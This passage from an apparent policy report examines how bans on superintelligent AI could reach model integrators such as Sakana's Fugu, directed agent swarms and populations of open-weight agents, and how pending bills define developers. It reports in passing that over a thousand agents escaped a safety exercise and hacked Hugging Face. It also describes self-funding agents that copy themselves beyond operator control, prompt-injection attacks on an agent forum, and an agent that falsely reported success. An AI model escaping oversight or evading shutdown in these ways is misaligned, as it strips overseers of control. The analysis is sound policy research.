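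Sakana AI's *Inference-Time Scaling and Collective Intelligence for Frontier AI* describes a search in which several models attempt a problem and an automatic checker scores their attempts. It extends an algorithm from *Wider or Deeper?* (Misaki, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) that chooses between starting a fresh attempt and improving an existing one. The multi-model version also selects which model to use, starting with a balanced mix and gradually shifting towards the models whose attempts score best.

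Sakana AI tested a search algorithm that can combine models from different vendors on 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require inferring a rule from a few demonstrations and applying it to a new case. The models wrote each rule as a program, which could be run to count how many demonstrations it reproduced. Each puzzle allowed up to 250 model calls. Asking OpenAI's o4-mini the same question repeatedly solved 23% of the puzzles, and using the search algorithm raised that to 27.5%. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 raised it to just over 30%, so the algorithm contributed more than the additional models did. Still, in at least one puzzle that no model could solve alone, DeepSeek-R1 found the answer by correcting a failed attempt from o4-mini.

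In these figures, a puzzle counts as solved if any attempt was right. When the system could submit only two answers, the contest's usual limit, it solved 19.2%. A program can reproduce every demonstration and still fail on the new case, so the checker wasn't enough to pick out the right attempt.

### Trained orchestrators

More recent systems use a small model trained to direct larger ones. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) describes one with 7 billion weights that writes instructions for other models and decides which of them work together. It outperformed every model it directed on difficult reasoning tests. *ToolOrchestra* (2025) describes an orchestrator with 8 billion weights that can call GPT-5. The orchestrator scored 37.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, and beat all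 the systems in the comparison at lower cost. *SciOrch* (2026) reports a smaller gain. Its orchestrator scored 56.66% on 240 science questions, 3.74 points above the best single model, or about nine more correct answers.

Fugu comes in several versions. The basic one is a router. Sakana AI ran every available model repeatedly on questions with known answers, trained the router to predict which would do best, and then refined it on complete programming tasks. Fugu Ultra builds on the Conductor and handles a request in four stages:

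1. The orchestrator reads the request and writes a plan of up to five steps.
2. For each step, it describes a subtask, names the model that should do it, and lists the earlier results that this model may read.
3. The models carry out their subtasks, using tools where necessary.
4. The system returns the output of the last step to the customer.

Sakana AI trained the orchestrator by reinforcement learning. A plan earned 0 if the software couldn't read it, 0.5 if it led to a wrong answer and 1 if it led to a right one.

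Sakana AI describes a test in which Fugu Ultra had to set up a server for software packages. Fugu Ultra assigned the setup to GPT-5.5, which checked that the server was reachable and reported success. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed the work and found that the check had reached a leftover server instead of the new one. GPT-5.5 used the review to finish the job. A router or a vote could not have corrected the mistake in the same way.

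The table shows some of Fugu Ultra's results alongside the best score from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Test | What it covers | Fugu Ultra | Best of the three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 73.7 | 69.2 (Claude) |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | Tasks on a computer's command line | 82.1 | 78.2 (GPT) |
| LiveCodeBench | Competitive programming | 93.2 | 88.5 (Gemini) |
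| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 95.5 | 94.3 (Gemini) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Hard questions from many fields | 50.0 | 49.8 (Claude) |
| Long Context Reasoning | Reasoning over long documents | 73.3 | 74.3 (GPT) |
| MRCRv2 | Finding details in long texts | 93.6 | 94.8 (GPT) |

Fugu Ultra won seven of the 11 tests, tied one and lost three. The smaller differences don't mean much, because Sakana AI took most of the single models' scores from their vendors, who may have run the tests differently. In a separate experiment on improving the training of a small model, Fugu Ultra's average error score was 0.9774 and the best single model's was 0.9781. That difference is smaller than the variation between Fugu Ultra's runs.

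Some of the gain may also come from using more computation. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares a single agent with five ways of organising a team of agents, allowing the same amount of reasoning in each case. The single agent did as well or better, except when it used the material it was given poorly. *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reports that a team making the same number of model calls as a single agent led by 1.5 points, which chance could easily explain. A team using two to three times as much computation as the single agent only tied with it.

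Both studies test whether dividing up the work helps, not whether different vendors' models complement one another. Comparing systems at equal cost also matters more to a customer than to a regulator, because a ban on superintelligence would presumably cover a superhuman combination of models however expensive it was to run.

Sakana AI compares Fugu Ultra's gains in coding to those from a new generation of a single model. If gains of that size are typical, an integrator might reach superintelligence somewhat before any of its vendors, but probably couldn't do so with models far below that level.

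One later result suggests that larger gains are possible. Sakana AI's *Introducing Fugu Max and Fugu Ultra v2* (2026) reports that Fugu Ultra v2 scored 48.3 on Chartography, a chart-interpretation test on which Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 29.5. Fugu Ultra v2 couldn't call Fable 5, but Sakana AI doesn't give separate scores for the models it did have available, so the gain may come more from one specialised model than from the combination.

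### What vendors and integrators can see and stop

A vendor sees the requests sent to its own model, the model's answers and the account that pays for them. It learns about the rest of the system only if the integrator includes that information in a request. In Fugu Ultra, a model can read another model's work on the current request only when the orchestrator's plan permits it. Sakana AI introduced this separation to improve performance, because the other models otherwise tended to follow the first model's approach. The separation also limits what each vendor can see, although the models can read the record of earlier requests in the same conversation.

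Combining models from different vendors makes contractual limits hard to enforce. A vendor could forbid customers to use its model as part of a superintelligent system, but it might not recognise a breach, because an integrator could divide a forbidden task into parts that look harmless and send them to different vendors.

Cutting off access is a stronger measure, and its effect depends on whether the integrator can find a substitute. In the three-step example, suppose one vendor withdraws its model and the remaining models are only 40% reliable at the step it handled. The success rate then falls from 86% to 36%. If the integrator finds a replacement that is 85% reliable at that step, the rate recovers to 77%.

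Sakana AI sells Fugu partly as protection against such a withdrawal. Its June 2026 launch statement, *Sakana Fugu*, cites the export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models as a reason not to depend on one vendor, and promises that Fugu will route around any provider that restricts access. The Decoder (2026) points out that Fugu still depends on the models it can call, including proprietary ones such as Claude Opus. By September, Sakana AI was describing Fugu Ultra v2 as drawing on replaceable open and specialised models and needing no particular closed frontier model. Vendors have less power to stop an integrator the more it can rely on open-weight models.

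The integrator sees the whole system and can shut it down, but customers see much less. According to Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu multi-agent system as a model*, the company does not disclose which models Fugu selects for a request or how it coordinates them. Customers of the basic version can exclude particular models, but those using Fugu Ultra or Fugu Max have to accept the company's selection. A regulator trying to find out which vendors had contributed to an answer would have to get the records from Sakana AI.

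### Whether the integrator is a developer

Sakana AI does most of what people expect of a developer. It trains the orchestrator, chooses the other models, tests the result and sells it under its own name. It also responds to legal requirements. It does not yet offer Fugu in the EU because it is still working to comply with European rules.

In another sense, an integrator isn't a developer. Other companies created most of the capability, and the integrator can't inspect or retrain the closed models it calls over the internet. Its own training run may be tiny. *ToolOrchestra* used 16 H100 chips for training. At full speed, these could perform about 4×10^22 FLOP in a month, less than half a percent of the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A simple voting system needs no training, so a rule based on training compute wouldn't cover it. Whether an integrator legally counts as a "provider" or "developer"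 depends on how each statute defines those terms.

It makes sense for a ban to treat the integrator as the developer of the combined system, because only the integrator can test it as a whole. Vendors that tested their models separately on the three-step task would each find a success rate of 15%, and none would have reason to expect the combined system's 86%. The integrator would need to repeat its tests whenever it changed the models. Sakana AI expects to spend only about two weeks training and evaluating an updated Fugu after a new frontier model comes out.

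This approach works less well when the orchestrator is free software. Sakana AI released its tree-search program, TreeQuest, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and modify it. Someone who runs TreeQuest on their own computer, with their own accounts at several vendors, is both the integrator and the customer. Sakana AI can stop publishing the program, but it can't switch off downloaded copies, so an order to do so would run into an incapacitation gap. Banning such software would also be difficult, since a programmer can write a basic voting system in a few lines of code.

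Vendors keep some control over users who rent closed models, because they can close those users' accounts. But 1,000 users running the same orchestrator may look like 1,000 unrelated customers, and each vendor would have to work out which of them were combining its model with others. Users who run open-weight models on their own machines don't need vendor accounts, so each of them would have to switch off their own copy.

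## Many operators running agents on downloadable weights

In the population case, a developer publishes a model's weights and 50,000 operators run agents on them. Most of what this requires already exists. The best open-weight model of December 2026 is about three months behind the best public closed model, free software turns such models into agents, and one website has attracted agents from some 17,000 owners. There is much less evidence that such a group can outperform its individual members, and most of it comes from small, deliberately designed teams.

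### How a population forms

A population of agents run by many operators begins with the release of a model's weights. In early November 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI posted the weights of its flagship model on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The company can't undo the release. Hu and Rong note that modified versions of an open-weight model circulate within days, and that filters and usage policies, which work for closed models, give no reliable protection once people have the weights.

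A developer therefore has to take precautions before release. Moonshot AI cut hacking data before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Other developers have done less. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks in its evaluation, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Z.ai can train its next model differently, but it can't repair the copies people already have.

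The largest downloadable models don't fit on a home computer. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 5.6 terabytes, or about 1.4 terabytes compressed, according to 问舟's 2026 report on a Chinese technology site, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so even the compressed version would need 18 of them, which would cost more than half a million dollars at 2025 prices. Most operators would have to rent such machines or choose a smaller model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip match the frontier within a year or less.

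Software then turns the model into an agent. OpenClaw, a free program, runs continuously on its owner's computer, connects to messaging services and carries out tasks. It works with many models. The owner configures it through a few text files, and an optional memory file carries information from one session to the next. Open-weight models can already handle long jobs in this role. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6* describes an agent that monitored the company's systems and responded to incidents for five days without human help.

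Operators also adapt their copies. They can change the harness or retrain the model itself with LoRA, a cheap method that needs only one graphics chip.

Finally, the agents need ways to deal with one another. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) lists several services that opened for this purpose. Agents post messages on Moltbook, a discussion forum. They can also pass on successful strategies through EvoMap and hire people for physical work through RentAHuman.

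### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind public closed models on 3 December 2026. That is the time since a public closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, first reached Kimi's score on a general index of AI progress. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot AI released Kimi's weights, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The comparison excludes companies' unreleased models, so the gap to the true frontier is probably longer.

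Other measures give somewhat larger gaps. Epoch AI found that the gap averaged four months between January and May 2026, and in October it put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a cybersecurity gap of four to seven months, measured with slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

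How far open models appear to lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. This may be because developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen. Kimi K3.1 Pro's ranking also varies by test. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) reports that it scored 55 on one index of general intelligence, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. But 问舟 reported that it came 13th overall on Agent Arena, which rates models on real users' sessions with agents.

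If these gaps persist, whatever the best public closed model can do will be available to every operator within three to ten months. Each agent in a population would still be a little weaker than the best single model of the time, so the agents' cooperation would have to make up that difference before it produced any new capability.

### Directed swarms and undirected populations

A large number of agents can have one operator or many. In a *directed swarm*, one operator starts all the agents and an orchestrator assigns their work. In an *undirected population*, many operators start agents separately, and nobody assigns the work.

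Moonshot AI sells a swarm of sub-agents directed by an orchestrator, which creates them as needed. Its Kimi K2.5 model, released in January 2026, could direct up to 100 sub-agents through 1,500 steps, and K2.6 raised this to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps in April. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) explains that Moonshot AI trained the orchestrator by reinforcement learning, with a score that penalises splitting up work when the split brings no real progress. The paper treats the figures for K2.6 as good evidence of what the company offers, though outsiders can't reproduce the training.

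The swarm's main advantage is speed, which Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm* puts at about 4.5 times that of a single agent. The gain in quality is smaller, with K2.6 scoring 83.2 alone and 86.3 as a swarm on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. Web research should suit a swarm particularly well, since the company recommends the feature for work that divides into parallel parts (Moonshot AI's *Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm*).

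The operator of a directed swarm can stop it, so a ban could treat that operator much like the integrator in the combination case. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* recounts that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped from a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. However, one developer was answerable for all of those agents.

Some groups of agents have many operators but, unlike an undirected population, also have a coordinator that could be stopped. Claw Groups, a research preview from Moonshot AI, lets users add agents running any model on any device. Moonshot's K2.6 model matches tasks to these agents and reassigns the work when one of them stalls. If K2.6 stopped coordinating, the agents would keep running on their owners' machines, but nothing would divide the work among them.

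### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, argue that such a population could become generally intelligent before any single model does. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can perform any task humans can routinely perform, and they call the distributed version *patchwork AGI*. Their argument has four premises:

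1. AI agents have uneven skills, so one is good at things that another does badly.
2. Agents can find others with the skills they lack, and delegate work to them or hire them.
3. These exchanges are cheap enough to happen often.
4. A group connected in this way can do things that none of its members can do.

Tomašev and colleagues give the example of producing a financial report. One agent searches for news and company filings, a second extracts the figures, a third runs the calculations, and a fourth assigns the tasks and writes the summary. They think agents could also connect without a central orchestrator, by borrowing or buying one another's skills. People might be part of the patchwork too, signing a contract or carrying out a physical task for it without knowing what the whole was doing.

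The change could be gradual, or sudden if someone introduces better software for distributing tasks. Either way, people might not recognise it at first. Tomašev and colleagues offer no experiments of their own and are describing a future network of agents. Their threshold is lower than most definitions of superintelligence, though close to the one in Sanders and Casar's bill.

### Uneven skills

Different models have different strengths. In Moonshot AI's own comparison, K2.6 scored 92.5 on a test of deep web research, compared with 81.9 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Gemini led by 44.4 to 34.7 on Humanity's Last Exam without tools.

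The population case has less of this variety because all its agents use the same weights. They can differ only in the harness, tools and information that each operator supplies. Tomašev and colleagues expect harnesses to create specialists, since a harness that improves an agent's work in one field can worsen its work in others.

The variety of agents seems to matter more than their number. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports that two diverse agents matched or beat 16 identical ones across seven benchmarks. The identical agents shared a model, prompts and settings, and each one added after the first few contributed almost nothing. By that standard, 50,000 agents with default settings would be little better than a handful, but agents with access to 50,000 different sets of private records might add much more.

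The premise may also weaken with time, as individual models become more general and have fewer gaps for other agents to fill. Tomašev and colleagues cited agents' inability to complete long tasks as one sign of patchy skills, and wrote that most models managed software tasks of less than three hours. In 2026, K2.6 worked on a financial trading engine for 13 hours and more than doubled the engine's typical throughput.

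### Finding and hiring other agents

Moltbook shows how easily agents can find one another. Matt Schlicht launched the forum on 28 January 2026, and within 72 hours it claimed 1.5 million registered agents, according to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026). Researchers at the security company Wiz then found only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. One researcher also showed that a single agent could register hundreds of thousands of accounts, so the number of accounts is a poor measure of how many agents took part.

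There is less evidence that they worked together. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) analyses 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments by 14,490 agents, or about one comment for every seven posts. It found that 18.4% of the posts contained instructions that another agent might act on. The researchers identified these by looking for commands and links, so the figure measures how often agents published instructions, not how often others followed them. *Form Without Function* (2026) also points out that Moltbook gave agents no reward or practical reason to participate, so a market where agents had to earn money might produce more cooperation.

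The owner of each Moltbook agent chose its underlying model, wrote its configuration files, and verified it by email and a post on X. Owners could also tell their agents what to post, but the counts of accounts and owners don't measure how often they did. Moltbook couldn't check how an owner had set up an agent because the configuration files stayed on the owner's private system (*Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?*, 2026).

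The forum's operator had a more powerful means of control, a file of instructions on Moltbook's server that each agent fetched every 30 minutes and followed step by step. The agents typically checked the latest posts and perhaps added one. Whoever could edit that file could change what all the agents did next. Many agents may also have depended on closed models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, whose vendors could have cut them off. Moltbook therefore depended on central parties much more than the population case assumes.

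### The cost of exchange

Tomašev and colleagues expect the number of connections between agents to depend on transaction costs, meaning the effort of finding a partner, agreeing on the work and checking the result. Common message formats reduce that effort. But even if sending a message is nearly free, the recipient uses compute to process it.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured this overhead in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, with teams of up to four agents and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Teams used 58% more tokens than a single agent when members worked separately and software joined their outputs, 263% more when they debated as equals, and 285% more when an orchestrator directed them. Teams with both an orchestrator and direct discussion used 515% more, or about six times as many tokens as a single agent.

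*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that token use grew with the square of the number of agents. This would be expected if every agent reads what every other agent writes, because *n* agents form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and 50,000 form about 1.25 billion, so a large population can only work if each agent communicates with a few others.

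An agent that hires strangers also has to guard against prompt injection, which adds the work of checking each message and result. In these attacks, a message contains hidden or misleading instructions meant to take control of the agent that reads it. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* cites a report that found 506 such attacks on Moltbook.

### When adding agents helps

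Kim and colleagues also compared how well the teams performed on six kinds of task, limiting each team to the same total amount of work as a single agent. The table gives average success rates across the models.

| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (orchestrator) | 57% better than one agent |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (debate among equals) | 35% worse than one agent |
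| Office tasks with many tools | 62.9% | 66.4% (debate among equals) | 11% worse than one agent |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% (orchestrator and discussion) | 44.4% (separate work) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (separate work) | 27.8% (orchestrator) |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (orchestrator and discussion) | 17.0% (separate work) |

The average change across all tasks and team structures was −0.3%, but results varied widely. Financial analysis, the example that Tomašev and colleagues chose, improved by 81% with an orchestrator. One agent could study regulation and news while another studied company filings and a third the effects on operations. Planning in Minecraft got worse with every kind of team. To make an object, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted it. A team gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory,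 which everyone could already see, and spent much of its budget on messages.

Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents tends to reduce performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This threshold is only a rough guide, because their statistical model explains 37% of the variation in cases it hasn't seen, and on the office tasks a team outperformed a single agent that succeeded 62.9% of the time. The software and command-line results rest on only 20 problems each, so differences of a point or so there could easily be due to chance.

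Kim and colleagues report that teams of agents working separately amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams under an orchestrator. These figures are estimates, based on records of the runs, of the extra work caused by poor coordination. By the simpler measure of failed tasks, teams had error rates only about 1.1 to 1.3 times those of a single agent.

Larger groups of agents don't perform much better. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* finds that performance first rises with the number of agents, then peaks and declines. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy on logic and abstract algebra fell by 27.45% when the number of agents increased from one to eight. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) concludes that those who propose a multi-agent design for agents that serve users should have to prove its value.

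Most importantly, Kim and colleagues held the total amount of work constant, while each new operator in a population brings another computer, so their experiments make a population look worse than it would be. But a researcher also chose the structure of every team, which nobody does in an undirected population, and that makes a population look better than it would be. The largest of these groups had a few dozen agents at most, so predictions about 50,000 are uncertain in either direction.

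### Copied errors and the example of firms

Coordination costs limit how much agents can communicate, and copied errors limit how much they gain from it. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a way to estimate the second limit from a small trial by fitting a curve to the number of agents that contribute independent evidence. If the curve's exponent, β, is close to zero, the group has reached a hard ceiling, and if β is positive, new agents still add something. Under the earlier formula for correlated judges, even 50,000 judges with a correlation of 0.56 would be worth fewer than 1.8 independent ones. Hossain and colleagues found that correlation among three vendors' models, and agents running the same weights would probably share more errors.

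This ceiling applies when the agents all answer the same question. It matters less when they divide up a task, as people do in firms and markets. Tomašev and colleagues base much of their case on that comparison.

A firm avoids most of the communication burden through hierarchy. Connecting 50,000 agents in a tree takes 49,999 links, compared with 1.25 billion to connect every pair. If each coordinator handles ten others, a message from the top reaches everyone in five steps. But a hierarchy has someone at the top, so a population of agents organised like a firm for efficiency would become a directed swarm, and a ban could target whoever ran it.

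A market needs no one in charge. A buyer only has to know the price and whether the result is good, and prices show which skills are scarce. Tomašev and colleagues add that the best models are too expensive for most tasks, which creates demand for many cheap specialists. Markets also reduce copied errors when buyers can test what they receive, for instance by running a program. They help less when nobody can check the answer, because a buyer running the same weights as the seller may well make the same mistake.

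The comparison has another weakness, which Tomašev and colleagues partly acknowledge. Large human organisations waste a lot of effort on coordination, and centralised AI systems may waste less. If so, one company running 50,000 agents under a good orchestrator would have an advantage over 50,000 strangers trading with one another. Demand for cheap specialists doesn't change this much, because it concerns ordinary work, while superhuman work might justify paying for the most expensive system available.

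A directed swarm therefore seems the more likely route to superhuman performance with open-weight models, at least at first. The population case becomes more plausible if someone publishes a much better orchestrator as free software. Thousands of operators could install it within days, and their agents might start working together far more effectively even though no operator intended to build anything new.

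### Agents that pay for themselves

Every agent in the population case has an operator who can switch it off. In the extreme case, an agent pays for the computers it runs on with money it earns itself. Hu and Rong describe agents that control their own cryptocurrency, and point to Spore.fun, an experiment in which agents issue tokens and pay their own computing costs. Once an agent's tokens are worth enough, it creates altered copies of itself, and no person has to approve each one.

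An agent that earns the money for its own computing can keep running after its operator loses interest or runs out of money, so a regulator can't rely on either to stop it. The person who launched it may be anonymous, which creates an accountability gap, or known but unable to stop it, which creates an incapacitation gap. The agent still depends on the people who buy its tokens or services and those who own the machines it runs on, even if neither group knows what it is doing. If its income stays below its computing costs for long enough, it stops running.

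## Whom existing and proposed rules name

A regulator may have nobody to punish if a self-funding agent has an anonymous owner. In the training, combination and population cases, an investigator could probably find most of the owners, vendors, integrators and operators, so whether a ban covers them depends largely on its wording. Most current proposals cover the integrator fairly well. They are less clear about people who train a model jointly, and they barely cover 50,000 operators unless each operator's agent breaks the rule on its own.

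### Four conditions for an enforceable rule

Hu and Rong set out four conditions that any rule addressed to people depends on, whether it requires a licence or threatens prison:

1. *Identifiability*: there is a person or organisation that an authority can instruct, license or punish.
2. *Detectability*: the authority can observe and document whether that party complies.
3. *Jurisdiction*: some governing body has legitimate authority over that party.
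4. *Responsiveness*: the party can understand the rule, weigh the penalty and change what the system does.

Responsiveness requires control as well as understanding, so it fails wherever there is an incapacitation gap.

Each of the three cases makes different conditions hard to meet. Jurisdiction is a particular problem in the training case. If 300 of the 1,000 owners lived in the United States and dropped out of the run because of an American ban, the other 700 could finish it by training 43% longer. Hu and Rong mention Bitcoin mining as a precedent, since it moved to other countries after China banned it in 2021. In the combination case, a vendor sees only the requests to its own model, so it may not detect a breach. In the population case, each operator can respond to an order, but only for their own agents.

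Detection could become harder for all three if the system runs in a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed area of a chip whose contents even the machine's administrator cannot inspect. Hu and Rong point out that rules based on monitoring or activity logs depend on somebody being able to see what the system is doing.

Where no responsible person can be found, the AI system cannot bear the legal duty instead. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* explains that the law imposes duties on persons, and AI agents are not persons. The essay discusses a proposal to design agents that refuse to act illegally on behalf of the people they serve, but a legal requirement to design them this way would still have to bind the people who build them.

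### Many hands, responsibility gaps and accountability gaps

Hu and Rong distinguish an *accountability gap*, in which a rule does not identify the party it applies to, from two older ideas. Dennis Thompson's problem of *many hands*, from 1980, arises when so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to say how responsible each one is. Andreas Matthias's *responsibility gap*, from 2004, arises when the people behind a machine are known but had too little knowledge or control to deserve blame for what it did.

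Suppose a model helps someone attack a power grid. If 1,000 known owners trained it together, this is a problem of many hands. If one known company trained it but could not have predicted or prevented its behaviour, there may be a responsibility gap. If the developers used pseudonyms and nobody can trace them, there is an accountability gap.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A rule for sharing responsibility can deal with many hands. A duty to test a system before release can narrow a responsibility gap by giving the developer knowledge it would otherwise lack. Neither helps if the authorities don't know whom to address. Hu and Rong argue that a fully decentralised system may have no responsible person at all, so spreading responsibility among the people involved would not work either.

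One objection to that argument is that there are people at every layer of decentralised AI, which Hu and Rong divide into weights, training, compute, harness, identity and ownership. The Covenant-72B run had a known organiser and a known storage company, and even in the Spore.fun experiment with self-copying agents, someone launched the first ones. An anonymous developer is hard to find but still exists. Hu and Rong's own solution also depends on people, since they want governance to focus on those who build the underlying protocols.

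The objection seems right about most systems that exist today, so true accountability gaps are rarer than Hu and Rong suggest. But a court also has to hold the right person liable. Hu and Rong cite Madeleine Elish's idea of a *moral crumple zone*, in which the nearest human takes the blame for an automated system they barely controlled. Cloudflare, whose storage service carried Covenant-72B's updates, would be easy to find and sue, but storing files for a customer is very different from deciding to train a model. A good rule should therefore identify the contributors whose conduct it is meant to change.

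### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar published a short summary of their bill on 3 September 2026 and unveiled the bill on 23 September. According to the summary, no "person or entity" may develop or deploy a superintelligent system. Those words would cover a volunteer with one graphics chip as well as a large company.

The sponsors mainly had large companies in mind. The press release *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, promises to hold "frontier labs" to their own commitments to stop if their technology becomes unsafe. Entities would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution and so suits companies better than loose groups of strangers, who have no corporation to dissolve. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, though Cappelletti (2026),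 in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, says this would apply only in some cases.

The definition of superintelligence narrowed during September. The summary included systems that only match human performance. The bill covers systems that exceed human performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). A system that only matches human performance could still meet the bill's other test, the ability to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

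The summary also covered any system that "can easily be modified" to reach the threshold. Press reports on the bill don't mention this phrase, so the bill may not include it. The phrase would matter a lot to vendors whose models are combined with others. In the earlier three-step example, combining three models raised the success rate from 15% to 86%. If adding an orchestrator and two other models counts as an easy modification, each vendor might have developed a banned system just by selling access to its own model.

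The phrase would also create a timing problem for open-weight developers. A model that nobody could easily turn into a superintelligence in January might qualify in June because a stranger had published a better orchestrator. The developer could not have known this when it released the model, and could not recall the weights afterward. Without the phrase, the developer would face less legal risk, but a regulator would have to pursue the people who modified the model.

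The bill would also pause work on advanced AI systems, which its sponsors define as systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. According to Stan, the pause would start at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. Any company that built or sold advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. Firms would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). In the training case, someone would have to file the plan and hold the charter for the whole group, but the owners might have no one with authority to do so.

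Sanders and Casar would also punish attempts to "circumvent" the pause or the ban. A company might train three models with 9×10^24 operations each, then join them with an orchestrator. No single model would reach the threshold, although the total would be 2.7×10^25. The circumvention rule would probably cover this if the company's purpose was to avoid the pause. It fits an ordinary integrator less well, who may buy three existing models because that is cheaper than training one.

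Another part of the bill may matter more in the population case. Roll Call reports that Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign, so the provision's effect is uncertain. If it is a ban, it would apply to each agent separately. An agent that rewrote its own harness might violate it, and the ban could bind that agent's operator whether or not 50,000 agents count as one system. But the ban might also cover many ordinary agents, since adjusting their own instructions is useful for harmless work too.

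### Two bills with wider definitions

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) would require developers to submit their most powerful systems to a federal testing programme. It would not ban superintelligence, but its definition of a developer is unusually wide. The definition covers anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an advanced system for use in interstate or foreign commerce, including by taking steps to start a training run.

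The bill's threshold for an advanced system is more than 10^26 operations, according to Legisletter, which is ten times the level in the Sanders–Casar pause. A joint run of 10^25 operations would therefore fall outside the bill. If the same 1,000 owners used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, the definition could cover those who wrote the software, whoever started the run, and perhaps every contributor as someone who helped to produce the model.

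The word "owns" raises a similar question in the population case. If anyone who downloads the weights of a sufficiently large model owns an advanced system, all 50,000 operators might have to join the testing programme. The minimum fine is $1 million a day for each violator, so the fines would total at least $50 billion a day if everyone refused. A court might instead interpret ownership as holding the rights to the model, which would exclude most operators.

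The U.S. Senate bill defines deployment as releasing, selling or providing access to a system outside the developer's custody, and it explicitly includes open-source release. The developer in the population case would therefore have to comply before publishing the weights. Someone who then ran an agent privately would not ordinarily be deploying it, because they would not be giving anyone else access.

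Anyone who substantially modified a covered model and published the result would have to comply with the bill separately, even if the original developer had already complied. This is because the bill forbids a person to deploy an advanced system unless "that person" complies, although Legisletter's summary refers to compliance by "the developer".

The definition doesn't settle whether the developer in joint training is all 1,000 owners together or only the person who started the run. If it is all the owners, the weights stay in the developer's custody as they pass between machines. If it is only the person who started the run, sending the weights to the other 999 owners might count as deployment on the first day.

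*The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, a commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticises a further gap in the bill, which does not require developers to disclose a system before they start training it or use it internally. The government might learn about a dangerous system only when the developer was ready to release it.

In Britain, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would prohibit developing, deploying or operating superintelligent systems. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Covering operation helps because operators keep the agents running in the population case. But each operator runs only an ordinary agent, so a prosecutor would still have to show that the agents formed one superintelligent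 system and that running a small part of it counted as operating the whole.

### The draft treaty and the Statement

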